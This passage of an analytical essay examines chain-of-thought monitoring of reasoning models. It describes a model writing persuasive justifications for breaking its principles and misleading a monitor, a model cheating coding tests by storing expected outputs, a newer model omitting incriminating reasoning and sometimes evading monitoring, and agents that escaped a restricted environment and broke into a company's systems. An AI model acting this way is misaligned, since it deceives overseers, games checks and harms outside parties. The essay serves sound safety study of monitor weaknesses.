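The other argument for monitoring is that developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only the final result, so the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. Its chain of thought may then contain things that training has taught it to leave out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, the reward model scored the argument itself, so the large rise in false positives there is a poor guide to what happens when nobody rewards the reasoning.

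### Unfaithful reasoning and incomplete reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model actually reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models. The test labelled at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. They argue that many of these chains are merely incomplete, because a short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer.

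Other tests support them in part. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, this happened with up to 60% of the chains that counted as unfaithful in the hint test, but the figure was often much lower for other models and hints.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models try each question many times. If *n* attempts give the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

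$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the answer.

These results are good evidence against the claim that written reasoning has nothing to do with the answer. They are less reassuring for monitoring, because a monitor normally reads only the chain of thought that led to an action. If 16 of 128 attempts mention a hint, the formula gives about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it, but the chance for any single attempt is only 12.5%. If that attempt omits a fact the monitor needs, the monitor is no better off because the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful.

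### When a model justifies breaking its instructions

Even perfectly faithful reasoning can mislead a monitor if the model reasoned toward a conclusion it already favoured. Howe and Carroll (2025) call this motivated reasoning in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. The model may accept a bad argument and write it down accurately, and the argument may then convince the monitor too.

They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a preference, then told it to follow written principles that required the opposite. In one of five settings, they rewarded the model for recommending immediate gains, then gave it principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to justify its choice. One model trained to comply with harmful requests argued that a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to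 fight racism.

The monitor was another copy of Llama 3 8B, without this training. It judged each response twice, once from the principles and the final answer alone and once with the reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor caught without the reasoning but approved with it. That number rose over training in all five settings.

This is direct evidence that models can write persuasive justifications without a researcher supplying them, and that these justifications can mislead a monitor. It is still unclear how large the problem is, for several reasons.

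The model broke its principles more often as training continued, so the monitor could have missed more violations even if each justification was no more convincing than before. The number of violations it missed also leaves out any that it caught only because it read the reasoning, so that number can't show whether reading the reasoning did the monitor more harm than good.

Reading the reasoning could also add little on these tasks, because a monitor can see from the answer alone that a model has recommended the immediate gain. But in the case of the deleted customer records, the reasoning might be the only sign that the agent knew what it was deleting.

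The monitor and the trained model also started from the same model, so the monitor may have been unusually lenient, as LLM judges often are toward their own errors. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning mode on, did much better and was fooled in no more than two of about 60 cases at any stage of training. In one of these cases, a model chose an immediate reward and remarked that it might not even need the money in a year. Gemini accepted this as consistent with principles that favoured long-term benefit.

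Running a strong monitor on everything is expensive, so a developer might have a small one pass suspicious cases on to a larger one. Howe and Carroll warn that the small monitor won't pass on a case if the reasoning leads it to judge that nothing is wrong. Their design suggests a partial remedy: run the small monitor both with and without the reasoning, and pass on anything that either run flags. By definition, this would catch every case they counted. It would require an extra run and probably cause more false alarms.

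### Why graders should not read the reasoning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for training the company's most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitors.

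A monitor only reads the reasoning, but a grader's verdict becomes a reward. The following example shows what could happen if a grader read the reasoning too. Three attempts at a programming task all pass the tests, but two cheat by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

| Attempt | What the reasoning contains | Reward if the grader sees only test results | Reward if the grader also reads the reasoning |
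|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | An account of how the program works | 1 | 1 |
| Stored outputs | "I'll just store the expected outputs" | 1 | 0 |
| Stored outputs | "I've checked that this handles every case" | 1 | 1 |

Training compares attempts at the same task, so it favours none of these three when the grader sees only the results. When the grader also reads the reasoning, the average reward falls to 2/3. The admitted cheat then scores 2/3 below average, and the other two attempts score 1/3 above it. Training therefore discourages admitted cheating but rewards the cheat with the false claim as much as the real solution.

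Because real graders miss some cheats, training can teach a model to exploit their mistakes. The model may then write reasoning that also persuades the monitor, especially if the grader and the monitor are similar models.

Graders that can't see a model's reasoning miss admissions that would help them detect cheating. OpenAI's guidelines also call for graders that penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Those graders have to recognise the exploits from the models' actions and results.

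The rule is also easy to break by accident. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, automated graders read the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI looked for damage to monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. A developer therefore needs to check what each grader receives, even if the policy is clear.

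Even with strict separation, training can shape the reasoning in other ways. Korbak and colleagues note that a model uses many of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers. Training it to write pleasing answers could therefore also change how it reasons. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, it can also influence their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings may pass on the effect without ever reading the reasoning.

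Motivated reasoning doesn't require a grader that reads the reasoning either. In four of Howe and Carroll's five settings, a simple rule rewarded the model only for its recommendation, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, so the model gained nothing by arguing well. It still wrote misleading justifications when later instructions conflicted with what it had learned. The prompts may have encouraged this by asking the model what it thought the correct answer was before it went through the principles. When the researchers left out that question, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily.

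### What has changed with newer models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring. But by September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. The new model sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so.

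The documentation for OpenAI's Astra model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Another passage, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. This is a problem of missing evidence rather than persuasion, so even a monitor strong enough to recognise a bad excuse can't find an admission that the model never wrote.

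Lower monitorability also makes good safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could come from missed misbehaviour. A monitor that caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's would flag the second model half as often even if both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI reports other evaluations in Astra's favour, so the improvement may well be real, but the number of flags isn't enough to show it.

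OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

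The argument that hard tasks force a model to think in writing gets weaker as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can reuse the same layers before writing the next token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

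OpenAI combines chain-of-thought monitoring with other safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside alignment training and restricted environments. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring combines probes of the model's internal activity, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can examine the full record.

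OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but an escape is visible in an agent's actions, whatever reasons the agent gives. The replay doesn't test cases where the monitor has to determine whether a claimed permission is genuine. Probes also need separate testing, because the one Wen and colleagues tried performed poorly.

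Outside assessors may provide better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, will work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards.

Monitorability may soon affect which models companies can build. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The choice of measure would then matter. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A clear, detailed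 justification for breaking the rules could score well on both, so a developer would also have to measure how often monitors miss misbehaviour in runs known to contain it.
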